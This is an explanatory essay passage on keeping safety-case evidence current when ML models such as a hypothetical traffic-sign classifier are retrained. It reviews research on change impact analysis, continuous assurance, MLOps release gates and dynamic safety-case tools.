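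Suppose v4 makes 90 dangerous misreadings, 15 of them in fog. The old classifier made 106, including 50 in fog. The total has fallen, but errors outside fog have risen from 56 to 75, which may be partly chance. An automatic check against the limit of 148 would pass v4, and the team won't notice the rise unless it has a separate check for each kind of weather or somebody reads the breakdown. A safety engineer might reject v4 even though it passes the check if, for example, most of the new errors were on 30 signs near schools.

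Evidence can also become outdated while the classifier's model file and its hash stay the same. If the manufacturer starts selling the car in France, the test images no longer represent the intended roads. The team would have to collect and label new images, and the safety engineer would have to review the hazards and the limit. This could take far longer than retraining the classifier.

### From manual updates to continuous assurance

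Keeping evidence current was already difficult before learned components became common. In *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice*, de la Vara, Borg and colleagues (2016) asked practitioners how they work out which safety evidence a change affects. The 97 valid responses came from 28 countries and 16 fields of application. Respondents most often did this work entirely by hand, and they complained of too little tool support. None reported using a commercial tool for every type of artefact.

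The survey is ten years old and covers safety-critical systems in general, so it can't show how teams that retrain models work today, but it does show that notebooks didn't create the problem.

de la Vara and colleagues also point out that in many fields, people must formally review a tool's output unless the tool is qualified, meaning that somebody has formally shown its output to be suitable. This could limit the benefits of automatic updates. If ETB wrongly concluded that a change didn't affect the sign test, the old result would stay in the case without a warning. The manufacturer might therefore have to qualify ETB or review its decisions by hand, which would take back some of the time saved.

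*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes similar problems. It cites work that finds maintaining safety cases is largely manual, costly and error-prone. The same work finds that methods for tracing changes are often too pessimistic, so engineers may repeat tests unnecessarily.

They propose a framework that covers design, operation and later changes, but so far they have put only the design phase into practice. Their software redraws part of a GSN argument when there are new results from PRISM, a program that calculates how likely a system is to behave in certain ways. They still link results from RoboChart, their other verification method, by hand. Their example is an imagined robot that inspects a nuclear store and slows down or stops when radiation gets too high.

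In the planned later phases, monitors would reopen a claim if confidence in it fell below a set level. After an update, a further analysis would sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and the team would use estimates of cost and importance to decide which to repair first. For classifier v4, the old test count is clearly invalid and the label recheck is clearly valid, but whether the test images are still unseen would be uncertain until someone asks how the team chose the new training data.

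People who run ML models in production have developed some of the same functions separately. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how teams put principles such as safety and fairness into practice. Some of the methods detect when incoming data start to differ from the training data. Others automatically block a release if the model misses a threshold or lacks a verifiable record of where it came from. Such a block could keep v4 out of the car until a test report with v4's hash existed.

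Many of the 44 studies propose designs or prototypes, and fewer test them under realistic production conditions. Nirujan and colleagues also find that these methods rarely connect monitoring, records of the model's history, human responsibility and compliance evidence in a single process. The reviewers' initial agreement on which full articles to include was only 0.28, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They resolved the disagreements by discussion, but another team might have chosen a different set of studies.

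### A proposed builder, validator and registry

If several organisations rely on the same assurance case, they also need a way to share its current version. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes three connected tools for this, each for different users.

Developers would use the builder, which would import risk assessments and test results and update the safety case after each round of design or testing. Government bodies or accredited third parties would use the validator to check that the case is complete, that the evidence is authentic and that it meets the relevant standards. The registry would store approved versions so oversight bodies could compare systems and trace changes.

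This is a proposal for how the parts would work together, and much of the validator's work would be hard to automate. Software can check that a test report exists and has the right hash, but Lee and colleagues also want the validator to help determine whether the safety measures still work, which is much harder. A builder that updates the case after every test could also make it look current before anybody has reconsidered the argument.

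Lee and colleagues give a good reason for frequent updates, though. Many applications depend on an LLM that belongs to another company, which may change it without notice. The team that owns the safety case then can't decide when its evidence expires, and may not know that it has. The sign classifier's team at least knows when it has trained v4.

The company that develops the LLM knows when it changes the model, so it could connect its own evaluation code to a safety case. Lee and colleagues describe a design by Cârlan and colleagues, the Dynamic Safety Case Management System, that links claims about advanced general-purpose models to measurements and partly automates revising the case. The demonstration uses a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. If a new version scored higher on a hacking test, the developer could use such a link to find which claims to revise.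 The demonstration is evidence that the connection is technically possible, but not that any developer relies on it when deciding whether to release a model.
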